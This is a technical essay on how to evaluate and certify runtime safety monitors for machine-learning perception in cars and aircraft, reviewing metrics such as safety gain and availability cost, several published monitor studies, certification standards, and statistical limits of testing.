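To protect people, a monitor must reject wrong outputs, but it must also let through enough correct ones for the car or aircraft to be useful. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that capture both requirements.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

In the simplest version, each output is right or wrong, and the monitor accepts or rejects it. For n outputs:

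safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

Suppose the engineers give the hypothetical car detector a rule that rejects every "night, low contrast" frame. The rule rejects 10,000 of the 100,000 frames, including 900 misses, so its safety gain is 0.009. It accepts the other 1,100 misses, so the residual hazard is 0.011. It also discards 9,100 correct detections, so its availability cost is 0.091.

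Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's own error rate, here 0.02. Any monitor can reach the maximum safety gain by rejecting everything, so it helps to compare a monitor with one that rejects the same number of outputs at random. Precision and lift, which the engineers used earlier to test descriptions, also work for alarms:

precision = safety gain / (safety gain + availability cost)

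lift = precision / (safety gain + residual hazard)

The night rule has a lift of 4.5, so it prevents 4.5 times as many misses as rejecting 10,000 frames at random would.

### Fuzzy rules for a car detector

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built an explainable monitor for YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. They ran the detector on 8,753 driving images from BDD100K, using 6,127 to train the monitor and 2,626 to test it. They described each image by eight attributes: weather, scene, time of day, whether it was blurry, whether it had low contrast, and numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. The monitor uses only these attributes, not the image.

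It learns its rules as follows:

1. The researchers record for each training image whether the detector missed an object.
2. An algorithm goes through the images one at a time and groups those with similar attributes into "dataclouds". The average attributes of a cloud form its prototype p.
3. An image with attributes o belongs to the cloud to the degree μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²), where σ measures the cloud's spread. The value is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of σ.
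4. Each cloud gets a rule of the form "if the image resembles this prototype, then predict a miss by this weighted sum of its attributes".

The algorithm produced ten clouds. The detector seemed reliable in eight of them and unreliable in the other two. Salvi and colleagues turned this result into an operational design domain, written in the format of an international standard:

- **Included weather:** clear, snowy, overcast or partly cloudy
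- **Included scenes:** city streets and highways
- **Included times:** day, dawn or dusk, and night
- **Excluded:** clear nights on city streets with brightness 18.167, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12
- **Excluded:** overcast days on city streets with brightness 111.2, contrast 3.284 and clearness 0.48

The excluded nights resemble Group A, and most people could picture them. The excluded days are harder to picture because they are ordinary overcast days in the city, and only three image-quality numbers separate them from the overcast days on which the car may drive. A test driver told to avoid these conditions wouldn't know when to stop.

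The written text also leaves out σ, so a reader can't tell whether an overcast day with a brightness of 105 is excluded. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may represent its cloud poorly. The rules are also more complex than they look, because each one ends in a weighted sum with nine weights (one per attribute, plus a constant), which makes 90 weights across the ten rules.

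### The safety-case estimate

Salvi and colleagues used the eight reliable clouds to estimate how often the detector would miss a stopped car ahead. They multiplied three numbers:

- a miss rate of 0.232 across the eight clouds, with an allowance for sampling error
- a chance of 0.0022 per frame of coming upon a stopped car, assuming one every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and ten frames per second
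- a chance of 1 that a miss leads to a crash

The result is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about one crash in 2,000 frames. At ten frames per second, that is about 18 crashes per hour of driving.

No real car would crash that often, because the last assumption is deliberately pessimistic. In the scenario, the car's tracking software loses a stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash requires five more misses. If misses in successive frames were independent, 14 in a row would have a probability of 0.232¹⁴, and the car would crash about once in ten million hours. But successive frames of the same car look almost alike, so a detector that misses it once will often miss it again. The true rate could lie anywhere between these extremes. The clouds alone can't narrow this range, because they describe single images.

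### What the fuzzy monitor caught

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that their monitor increased safety more than state-of-the-art monitors while maintaining availability. Their results support only the availability claim. They compared their monitor with a random one and with three standard classifiers trained on the same data. In this test, an image counts as an error if the detector missed an object in it. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

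| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 1.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 1.0 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 1.2 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.8 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0175 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 1.3 |

The fuzzy monitor had the lowest safety gain, less than a tenth of the random monitor's. Its rates correspond to just 84 alarms in 2,626 images, and 46 of those alarms were correct. It therefore had the highest lift, but it caught only about 4% of the errors.

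Even the lift is uncertain. With 84 alarms, a precision of 55% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Every row uses the same detector, so safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same error rate, but the sums range from 0.396 to 0.475. Except for the random monitor's row, these rates are consistent with 1,088 errors divided by 2,626 images in some rows and by about 2,292 in others. The random monitor's lift should be close to 1 but is 1.2, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

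Salvi and colleagues also counted hazardous misses separately, meaning those in the region directly ahead of the car. On these, the fuzzy monitor had a safety gain of 0.0, a residual hazard of 0.005 and an availability cost of 0.032. These rates correspond to 13 hazardous misses, none of which the monitor caught. A monitor that raised as few alarms at random would also catch none about two-thirds of the time, so the test is too small to show that the rules are useless for hazardous misses. The neural network caught 11 of the 13, but it rejected 77% of all images to do so. Rejecting that many images at random would catch about ten.

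The researchers attribute the low safety gain to the design domain, which already restricted the detector to conditions in which it works reliably and so left the monitor little to catch. This could explain the result for hazardous misses, which are rare, but not for misses overall, because the detector still missed something in about four out of ten images.

A more likely explanation is that the eight attributes contain little information about misses. All the learned monitors used the same eight values, and none clearly beat random rejection, whether or not people could read its rules. This is an inference, since Salvi and colleagues didn't test a monitor with access to the images, but it fits the kind of error they counted. A detector can miss a small or half-hidden car in any weather, and the brightness of the whole image gives little information about a car that covers a tiny part of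 it.

### From single frames to accidents

A good score on single frames doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, so Guerin and colleagues compare how the whole system behaves with and without the monitor. In one experiment, they simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor made of two easily understood parts. One part raised an alarm when the image's contrast fell below a threshold, and the other when a detection box suddenly appeared in front of the car. The researchers ran 53 simulated drives with faults such as smoke, glare or image noise, and in each drive a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars.

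| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single frames, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and rarely interfered. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time because any alarm stopped the car and ended the drive. If false alarms occurred at random in 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames in a drive.

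A false alarm can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones making emergency landings in cities. It rejected 80% of the unsafe landing sites, but the safety gain was only 0.108 when they compared the sites the drone actually chose. Sometimes the monitor rejected the only good site, and the drone then had to open its parachute wherever it was.

*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, reports a similar gap. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks of how well and how early they predicted failures. But in the main test conditions, none was shown to have a lower total cost than never intervening. Much of the cost came from how the robot responded to alarms. When it tried a scripted recovery instead of stopping and starting over, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13.

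Even when two monitors reduce availability equally, people may be able to respond much more safely to the one with a describable rule. The three measures don't show this advantage. The rule "night, low contrast" rejects frames in long stretches that people can often predict, so a driver can take over once at dusk, or the operator can keep the car in the garage. An alarm based on an embedding may come without warning in the middle of a junction, where handing over is harder.

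### Monitors that use images and embeddings

A high-dimensional monitor can use information that no one has named, which should help with failures like Group B. For years, researchers mostly judged such monitors by how well they recognised out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Guérin and colleagues showed that even a monitor that does this perfectly misses many of the perception model's errors. They also compared six monitors in 54 test settings and found that the ranking changed when they counted detected errors instead of detected OOD images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's internal values, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at recognising OOD images. An engineer who picked a monitor by its OOD score could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

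The same study describes an easy way to improve the monitors. They usually learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and leaving out such images made the boxes much tighter. Across the 54 settings, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at 68%.

Most of these monitors produce a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold at which the monitor rejects an output. Published results often average over all thresholds, so they show that a good threshold may exist but not that anyone can find it in advance. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, such as unknown objects, blur and deliberate manipulation. They chose the thresholds with four different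 sets of images:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat to come
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- all of these together

Thresholds worked best when the researchers chose them using only ordinary images and examples of the threat the monitor would face. When engineers don't know the threat, they do better to use ordinary images alone, because a mixture of unrelated threats spreads out the scores of both correct and wrong outputs. The selection method also matters. When the researchers first chose thresholds by F1 score, the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases.

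This is a serious limit, since engineers install monitors largely to deal with threats they haven't foreseen. Explainable monitors have it too, because someone has to decide how little contrast counts as "low contrast". But an engineer can judge whether that cut-off makes sense by looking at frames just above and below it, which isn't possible with a cut-off like a distance of 14.2 in an embedding.

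### Learning the limits from damaged images

Engineers can also create the threats themselves. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier of German speed limit signs. They took 4,110 photographs and applied five levels of blur and five levels of haze in every combination, which gave 25 datasets. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each dataset and assigned a safety level:

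| Accuracy on the dataset | What the car should do | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit its speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over or stop | 3 |

A neural network trained to predict the safety level from a single image was right 92% of the time, while a monitor that always output "drive normally" would be right 60% of the time.

The 92% measures how well the monitor recognises the amount of damage, not how well it recognises errors. All images in a dataset have the same safety level, whether or not the classifier reads them correctly. If the classifier's accuracy on a dataset is 75%, the right answer for every image is "drive normally", including the quarter of signs that the classifier misreads. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers shuffled the damaged images before dividing them, so versions of the same photograph could appear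 in both the training and the test data.

The method is still interesting because it lies between the two kinds of monitor. Engineers choose what the monitor should detect, in this case blur and haze, but they can't follow how the network decides. Vardal and colleagues present it as a first demonstration and note that real blur and haze are uneven, and that people may switch off a monitor that gives too many false warnings.

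### Turning an explanation into an alarm

A monitor can also use explanations without being explainable itself. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitored a network that steers a simulated car directly from camera images. For each frame, it computed an attention map, a saliency map for the steering. In normal driving, the map mostly marked the edges of the lane. Before the car left the road, it often marked parts of the background too.

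The tool reduces each map to one number and raises an alarm if that number is too high for normal driving. The researchers tried three such numbers: the map's average brightness, the change in brightness since the last frame, and a second network's error in reproducing the map. They tested the tool on 349 failures. About a third came from bad weather, and the rest came from networks they had deliberately damaged.

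With the change in brightness, the tool warned of 99% of the failures one to three seconds in advance, compared with 86% for an earlier monitor that used only the camera images. Its precision was 44%, compared with 31% for the earlier monitor, so more than half of its alarms were false. The advantage was clearest for the damaged networks. Those tests took place in normal weather, so the camera images alone gave little sign of a problem.

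These results show that attention maps contain information about coming failures, even though a single map can look convincing when the model is wrong. But a person learns very little from the alarm. The published formula calculates the change in brightness as the difference between the average brightness of two maps. If the network's attention moved from the road to the trees while the average stayed the same, the score would be zero. A safety engineer could look at the map after an alarm, but would still have to guess what was wrong.

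### Three monitors for a landing system

The runway detector of Dario and colleagues allows a direct comparison between readable and high-dimensional monitors, because they tested both kinds on the same images. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone. The second checks the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of the image. The third checks whether the detector's internal values fall inside boxes learned from correct detections. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the results were:

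| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 1.1 |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 1.1 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 1.9 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 1.2 |

The single monitors improved safety by nearly the same amount, but the two readable ones needed almost twice as many alarms to do so. On these images, the readable monitors caught hardly more errors than random rejection would have. The monitor of internal values did clearly better, though most of its alarms were also false.

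Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. This is only slightly better than chance, since rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because their gains nearly add up when they are combined, but three monitors that reject images at random would also catch mostly different errors.

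The approach cone is still a reasonable rule. It is meant to keep the aircraft in the conditions for which the engineers have evidence, so it should reject an image from outside the cone even if the detector is right. But the certifier shouldn't count the rule as a way of catching errors.

The results are different when the images are damaged. The monitor of image statistics rejected every image with medium or heavy blur from a defocused lens, so it let no errors through. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71% of them. Rejecting so many images is tolerable if damaged images are rare, but it would make the system useless at a foggy airport.

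The monitor of internal values did worse on the noisiest images than random rejection would have. The detector was wrong on 82% of these images, but the monitor rejected only 13%, and just over a third of those rejections were correct. The monitor probably failed because it examines the internal values behind each box the detector draws. As *TRIM* (2026) notes, a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and then the monitor has nothing to examine.

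Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Their results also show that a single score for a monitor can mislead, because the best monitor depends on how often the aircraft will encounter fog or a faulty camera. Those frequencies can't be determined from the test set.

### Explaining an opaque monitor with a simpler one

Engineers who find that a high-dimensional monitor works better may try to explain it afterwards. A common method is to train a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree that imitates the monitor, and read that instead. Salvi and colleagues point out that a surrogate is an approximation that may not fully reflect the original. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the original.

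A surrogate can have high fidelity even if it explains nothing. Suppose the engineers build an opaque monitor for Group B that rejects 1,000 of the 100,000 frames. A surrogate that never rejects a frame agrees with the monitor on 99,000 frames, so its fidelity is 99%. A more useful surrogate might reject 500 of the same frames and 700 others, but its fidelity would be only 98.8% because it would disagree with the monitor on 1,200 frames. The engineers should therefore report how many of the monitor's rejections the surrogate reproduces and how many it adds.

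Even a good surrogate creates a problem for the certifier. If the opaque monitor runs in the car, the certifier has read only the surrogate's rules, and the two monitors may disagree on safety-critical frames. If the surrogate runs in the car, the certifier can check its rules, but the surrogate will catch only the misses those rules cover. Engineers then have to measure its safety gain separately, as they would for any other explainable monitor.

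Asking a model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Fog* (2026) examined driving models that write a short explanation of their plans. The researchers added noise to the camera images and treated a change in the explanation as an alarm. With mild noise, this caught 79% of the unsafe events and gave a false alarm in 4% of the safe cases. With severe noise, it caught only 63%, and false alarms rose to 27%. When the planned path went wrong, the explanations were still fluent but had little to do with safety. The method also needs a clean version of each image for comparison, so the researchers don't claim it could run in a car.

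### Does a readable monitor have to be worse?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones on carefully prepared data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age and medical history. This contradicts many engineers' assumption that a model becomes less accurate when people can read it. She also argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. She objects to explaining a complicated model with a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first. A surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. She concludes that engineers should build a readable model from the start.

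The fuzzy-rule study supports her view, but only weakly, because none of the monitors worked well. The neural network did no better than the readable rules when given the same eight attributes, so making the rules readable doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) provides better evidence. It tests how well monitors can predict the errors of two driving models, one that draws a map of the lanes and one that plans the car's path. For each model, it compares a monitor that uses the model's internal values with one that uses only quantities from outside the network. The table gives the scores for separating failures from successes (0.5 is chance).

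| Model | Internal values | Outside quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Lane map | 0.780 | 0.825 (the predicted map) |
| Path planning | 0.868 | 0.924 (the car's own state, the driving command and the planned path) |

Adding the internal values to the outside quantities gave no statistically clear improvement, so an engineer can sometimes do without the embedding. The outside quantities have plain meanings, but a learned monitor can still combine them in a way nobody can follow. The result may not carry over to missed cars, which can leave no trace in a detector's output.

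Among the landing monitors, the one that used internal values had the highest lift, which seems to count against Rudin's argument. But the monitors differed in their inputs as well as in how readable they were. A readable rule can fail because it combines its inputs too simply, or because the inputs don't contain the relevant information. Rudin's argument addresses only the first problem, since no rule can recover information that is missing from its inputs.

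Rudin applies her argument to images as well as tables of data. She describes classifiers that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, so that people can see which examples a decision is based on. A monitor could do the same and show the engineer five earlier misses that resemble the current frame. For Group B, however, the engineer would see five city streets with parked cars and still not know what they had in common.

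Some monitors combine readable rules with terms that the network supplies. The missing-feature check for the runway network does this with weights that people can inspect. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes rules about sequences of events, such as "a robot holding an object must not drop it before reaching the deposit box". The monitor uses embeddings to detect whether the robot is holding something. People can check the logic of such a rule, but they have to test whether the embedding recognises the situation correctly. The same would be true of a rule like "slow down if three frames in a row are type B".

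In the invented detector example, the engineers would lose some coverage by allowing only readable monitors. Suppose the neighbourhood of Group B contains 1,000 frames and an opaque monitor can recognise all of them.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night rule | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.091 |
| Opaque monitor for Group B | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Both | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.095 |

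Adding the opaque monitor more than halves the residual hazard and barely reduces availability. A better rule that people can read could do the same only if someone found a description of Group B. Until then, the engineers have to choose between leaving 600 misses in place and relying on a monitor when they can count its alarms but can't explain them.

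## Certifying safety when some failures have no description

The engineers now have a readable rule for Group A, perhaps an opaque monitor for Group B, and nothing for Group C. Whether a certifier can accept that depends partly on the rules, and some rules call for failure descriptions that the engineers don't have.

### What the rules require

In aviation, the most detailed guidance is a Concept Paper by EASA, the European regulator. Its second issue (2024) covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, provided their models stop learning before approval. EASA asks for "learning assurance", systematic work to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must also reach a specified level of performance and cope well enough with new or disturbed inputs.

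The same paper lists what different people need from explanations. Pilots need information that suits the operation. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need more detail, including where the model's boundaries lie and why it performs poorly in some parts of the input space. The engineers could report the poor performance for Group B but couldn't explain it.

EASA also treats a correct and complete operational design domain (ODD) as a precondition for good enough training data. It provides no further guidance on the concept, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method for writing an ODD.

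None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, and public comments closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not responded to the comments by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft third issue of the Concept Paper, which extends to operations where the responsible person is remote or absent.

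In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behavior of a system that learns from data. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for. Engineers can answer that question for Group A but not for Group B.

For cars, the central standard is ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera system misreading a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. For a known hazardous scenario, engineers look for the triggering condition, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, then change the design or restrict its use. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance on long test drives, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Group B fits neither category neatly,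 because engineers know about the failures but not the condition that triggers them.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI components, with requirements for data, safety analysis and monitoring in operation. ISO 34503 (2023) provides the terms for writing an ODD, grouped into scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. An engineer can use these terms to exclude dark nights, but not a region of a model's embedding space.

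The EU AI Act reaches cars and aircraft mostly indirectly. Article 2(2) exempts both from nearly all of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Act amends the laws on these products so that future rules about AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response. The requirements include managing known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which again favours failures that someone can describe. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), but neither date by itself brings a car detector or a landing system under them.

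| Requirement | Can engineers meet it for an opaque failure region? |
|---|---|
| Write down the conditions in which the system may operate (EASA, ISO 34503) | They can't exclude the region by name |
| Find the condition that triggers a known hazard (ISO 21448) | No |
| Explain poor performance in part of the input space (EASA) | No, but they can report it |
| Reach a specified level of performance (EASA) | Yes, by measuring it |
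| Show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable (ISO 21448) | Only with enough representative evidence |

### What remains after the exclusion

The total risk of a detector is the risk from failures that engineers can describe plus the risk from all the others:

R = Σ_k s_k · e_k · h_k + R_u

Here s_k is the share of driving in described region k, e_k is the miss rate there, and h_k is the average harm from a miss. R_u is the undescribed risk. Suppose for simplicity that every miss does the same harm.

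If the engineers exclude "night, low contrast" from the ODD, they remove 10,000 frames and 900 misses. That leaves 1,100 misses in 90,000 frames, so the miss rate falls by 39%, from 2% to 1.22%. But the engineers can't explain any of the remaining misses, so a certifier who saw only their list of explained failures would find every item resolved.

The engineers can still count misses that they can't describe. With 1,100 misses in 90,000 frames, the true rate in these conditions is between about 1.15% and 1.29%, if the frames are independent. Predicting the rate somewhere else is harder. Suppose 1,000 of the frames come from Group B's neighbourhood, and the detector misses 60% of the cars there. If such frames made up 5% of the total in a second city, the overall miss rate would rise from 1.2% to 3.5%.

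For Group A, the engineers could have compared the hours of darkness in the two cities. For Group B, they would have to run the detector on video from the second city and count the frames that fall in the neighbourhood. This requires no labels or description, but someone has to collect the video first, and the count can't be used to predict what will happen next winter.

Some failure regions may not appear in the test at all. Suppose a much better detector always fails in 1,000 tiny regions and nowhere else. Each region accounts for one frame in ten million, so the detector fails on 100 frames per million. A test of 100,000 frames would reveal about ten failures, nearly always all from different regions. If the engineers explain and repair all ten regions, the failure rate falls to 99 per million, and the next 100,000 frames will probably reveal about ten new failures.

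The engineers could have predicted this without explaining any of the failures. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, developed a formula that estimates how often unseen types will turn up. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the sample size. Here that gives 10 / 100,000, or 100 per million, which is very close to the true rate. To use the formula, the engineers need a way to tell whether two failures belong to the same region, but they don't need a name for either.

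### How much testing a bound requires

Suppose a detector makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. After 100,000 frames without an error, the error rate could still be 30 per million.

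For aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, n has to be about three billion hours. Airlines operate roughly forty million flights a year, according to Valentin and colleagues. If each lasted two hours, every commercial flight would have to carry the system for about 37 years without a catastrophic failure. A landing network doesn't have to meet the target alone if other parts of the aircraft catch its errors, but engineers then have to show that those parts catch them.

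Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts without a strong opinion and watches a system run for t hours without a failure has only about an even chance of seeing another t hours without one. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish such low failure rates in any feasible time.

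The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent, which is rarely true for perception models. If the 100,000 frames come from 1,000 clips of 100 nearly identical frames each, the test provides little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.003% to about 0.3%.

The second is that the system and its environment stay the same. A new city, season or camera can change how often the system encounters each failure region. Retraining changes the regions themselves, so the count should start again with each new version unless engineers can show that the old evidence still applies. Manufacturers of automated cars often retrain their models using data from their fleets.

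Testing can't show that conventional aircraft software meets its target failure rate either, but certifiers approve it because engineers have specified and reviewed every step. According to Valentin and colleagues, fatal accident rates have come within a factor of 10 to 100 of the target. This is the best argument for using explanations in certification, because understanding a mechanism can justify more confidence than any feasible test. But the argument applies to a model only to the extent that engineers understand it. Programmers can know they have reviewed every line of a program, but engineers who have explained ten failures of a neural network have no comparable assurance about the rest of it.

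### Why the failure rates can't be multiplied

A natural way around the testing problem is to combine two systems and multiply their failure rates. If a second detector also misses 2% of cars overall and the two err independently, both will miss the same car in only 0.04% of frames, or 40 of the 100,000.

The calculation fails if the same frames are difficult for both detectors. In the table, the two detectors have equal miss rates within each part of the original test, and their errors within each part are independent.

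| Part of the test | Frames | Miss rate of each detector | Frames in which both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, low contrast | 10,000 | 9% | 81 |
| Group B's neighbourhood | 1,000 | 60% | 360 |
| Everything else | 89,000 | 0.56% | 3 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2% | 444 |

Both detectors now miss the same car in 444 cases, 11 times the first estimate. About four fifths of these joint misses come from the region that nobody can describe. Engineers who knew only about the night frames could correct for those and still badly underestimate how often both detectors fail together.

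The same problem affects monitors. The correct formula is

P(accident) = P(model errs) · P(monitor fails | model errs)

where the second term depends on which errors the model makes. It can change whenever the model does, even if nobody touches the monitor.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network drove the car through city traffic. A separate monitor used LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and braked if the car was about to hit something. The monitor used no machine learning and didn't share its sensor with the network. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They recorded every drive without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor on to see whether the monitor would have prevented any crash.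 The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
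| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

More training made the network safer but the car as a whole slightly more dangerous, because most of the crashes the network learned to avoid were ones the monitor could prevent. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage once and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

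The simulated car crashed far more often than any real car, and all five versions came from one course of training. The fifth version with the monitor was also much safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. They conclude that engineers must assess the model and the monitor together after every change, which is much more work than testing each separately.

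The invented detector shows how a readable monitor can lose its value in the same way. The night rule catches 900 of the 2,000 misses, a coverage of 45%. If the engineers retrain the detector until its miss rate at night matches the 1.2% rate elsewhere, and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1,222 misses. The rule then catches 122 of them, or 10%. With the rule in place, 1,100 misses get through both before and after the retraining, so the engineers gain only the option of dropping the rule and letting the car drive at night.

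### What explanations contribute

Explanations are still useful in a safety case because they can expose faults that engineers can fix but a failure count can miss. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, gives the example of a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. If every test photograph of a bear also shows snow, the test score won't reveal the problem, but an explanation that marks the snow will, and so will a test that changes the background. The National Academies want engineers to check for such shortcuts before a system goes into use. They compare explanations to debugging tools, which are useful but labour-intensive.

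Explanations can also justify a limit on where the system may operate, and they give outsiders something specific to dispute. A certifier who receives only a miss rate of 2% has no obvious next question. If the engineers also describe the failures as "night, low contrast", the certifier can ask about tunnels and underground car parks, which may be just as dark at noon, and the engineers then have to test the detector there.

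However, none of this limits the size of R_u. Suppose a certifier must choose between two detectors. The first misses 2% of cars, and its makers can describe 45% of the misses. The second misses 0.5%, and its makers can describe none of them. Even after the first detector's makers exclude dark nights, it still misses 1.2% of cars, more than twice the second's rate. If both tests represent the roads where the detectors will be used, a rule requiring explanations would favour the more dangerous detector. The case for the first detector is stronger if the roads will be different, because its makers can predict at least part of how its miss rate will change.

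A working group of aircraft, rail and car companies also treats explainability and probabilistic assessment as separate problems. The group's *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists them as two of seven main challenges for certification.

To connect descriptions with measurements, the National Academies propose that engineers divide the operating domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios and verify the model's performance in each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. These targets would prevent a model's average performance from being improved at the expense of a rare, dangerous situation. Two teams could write the requirements separately, and close agreement between them would be a good sign. But the catalogue is itself an attribute vocabulary, so Group B would be hidden within a scenario such as "urban, daytime, parked cars",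 where the detector's miss rate of 1.8% looks unremarkable.

### Sensors that fail differently

A second sensor can protect against failures that nobody understands. Suppose a radar misses 2% of cars, and its misses are unrelated to whatever causes the camera's detector to fail. The radar will find about 1,960 of the 2,000 cars that the detector misses, including about 588 of the 600 in Group B, and the engineers don't need to know what those 600 have in common.

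The engineers have to measure this overlap, since a different sensor doesn't guarantee different failures. Heavy rain can impair a camera and a laser sensor at the same time. The LiDAR monitor in the simulation shared no sensor with the network, but its coverage still depended on the network's errors. A good test would run the radar on every frame in which the camera failed. If the radar found all 600 cars in Group B, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate on such frames below 0.5%, provided the frames are independent.

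Two detectors that use the same camera are less promising. If they learned from similar images, they may well share weaknesses, as the detectors Chen and colleagues tested did.

### Opaque monitors with measured performance

A certifier can also judge a monitor by its results. With the night exclusion in place, the opaque monitor for Group B would lower the miss rate from 1.2% to 0.56%, or 500 misses in 89,000 frames. An independent team can check this figure on new frames without understanding why the monitor raises any of its alarms.

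The figure holds only for the tested detector, monitor and mix of conditions. A certifier who can't interpret the monitor can't tell which changes would invalidate the result, so it is safest to repeat the test after any change. If the monitor used a readable rule, the certifier might see that a new camera with better night vision makes the old threshold obsolete.

Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs can also miss a new kind of object, because its embedding can be normal, as the dogs' embeddings were for the classifier trained on cats. Engineers can test such a monitor on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but the result is valid only if those objects resemble the ones the system will meet later. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

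### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee for a model that nobody can explain. Instead of a single answer, the model returns a set of possible answers, such as "car or van", and the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

1. Engineers take n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. For each example, they calculate a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output.
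3. They sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the error rate they are willing to accept.
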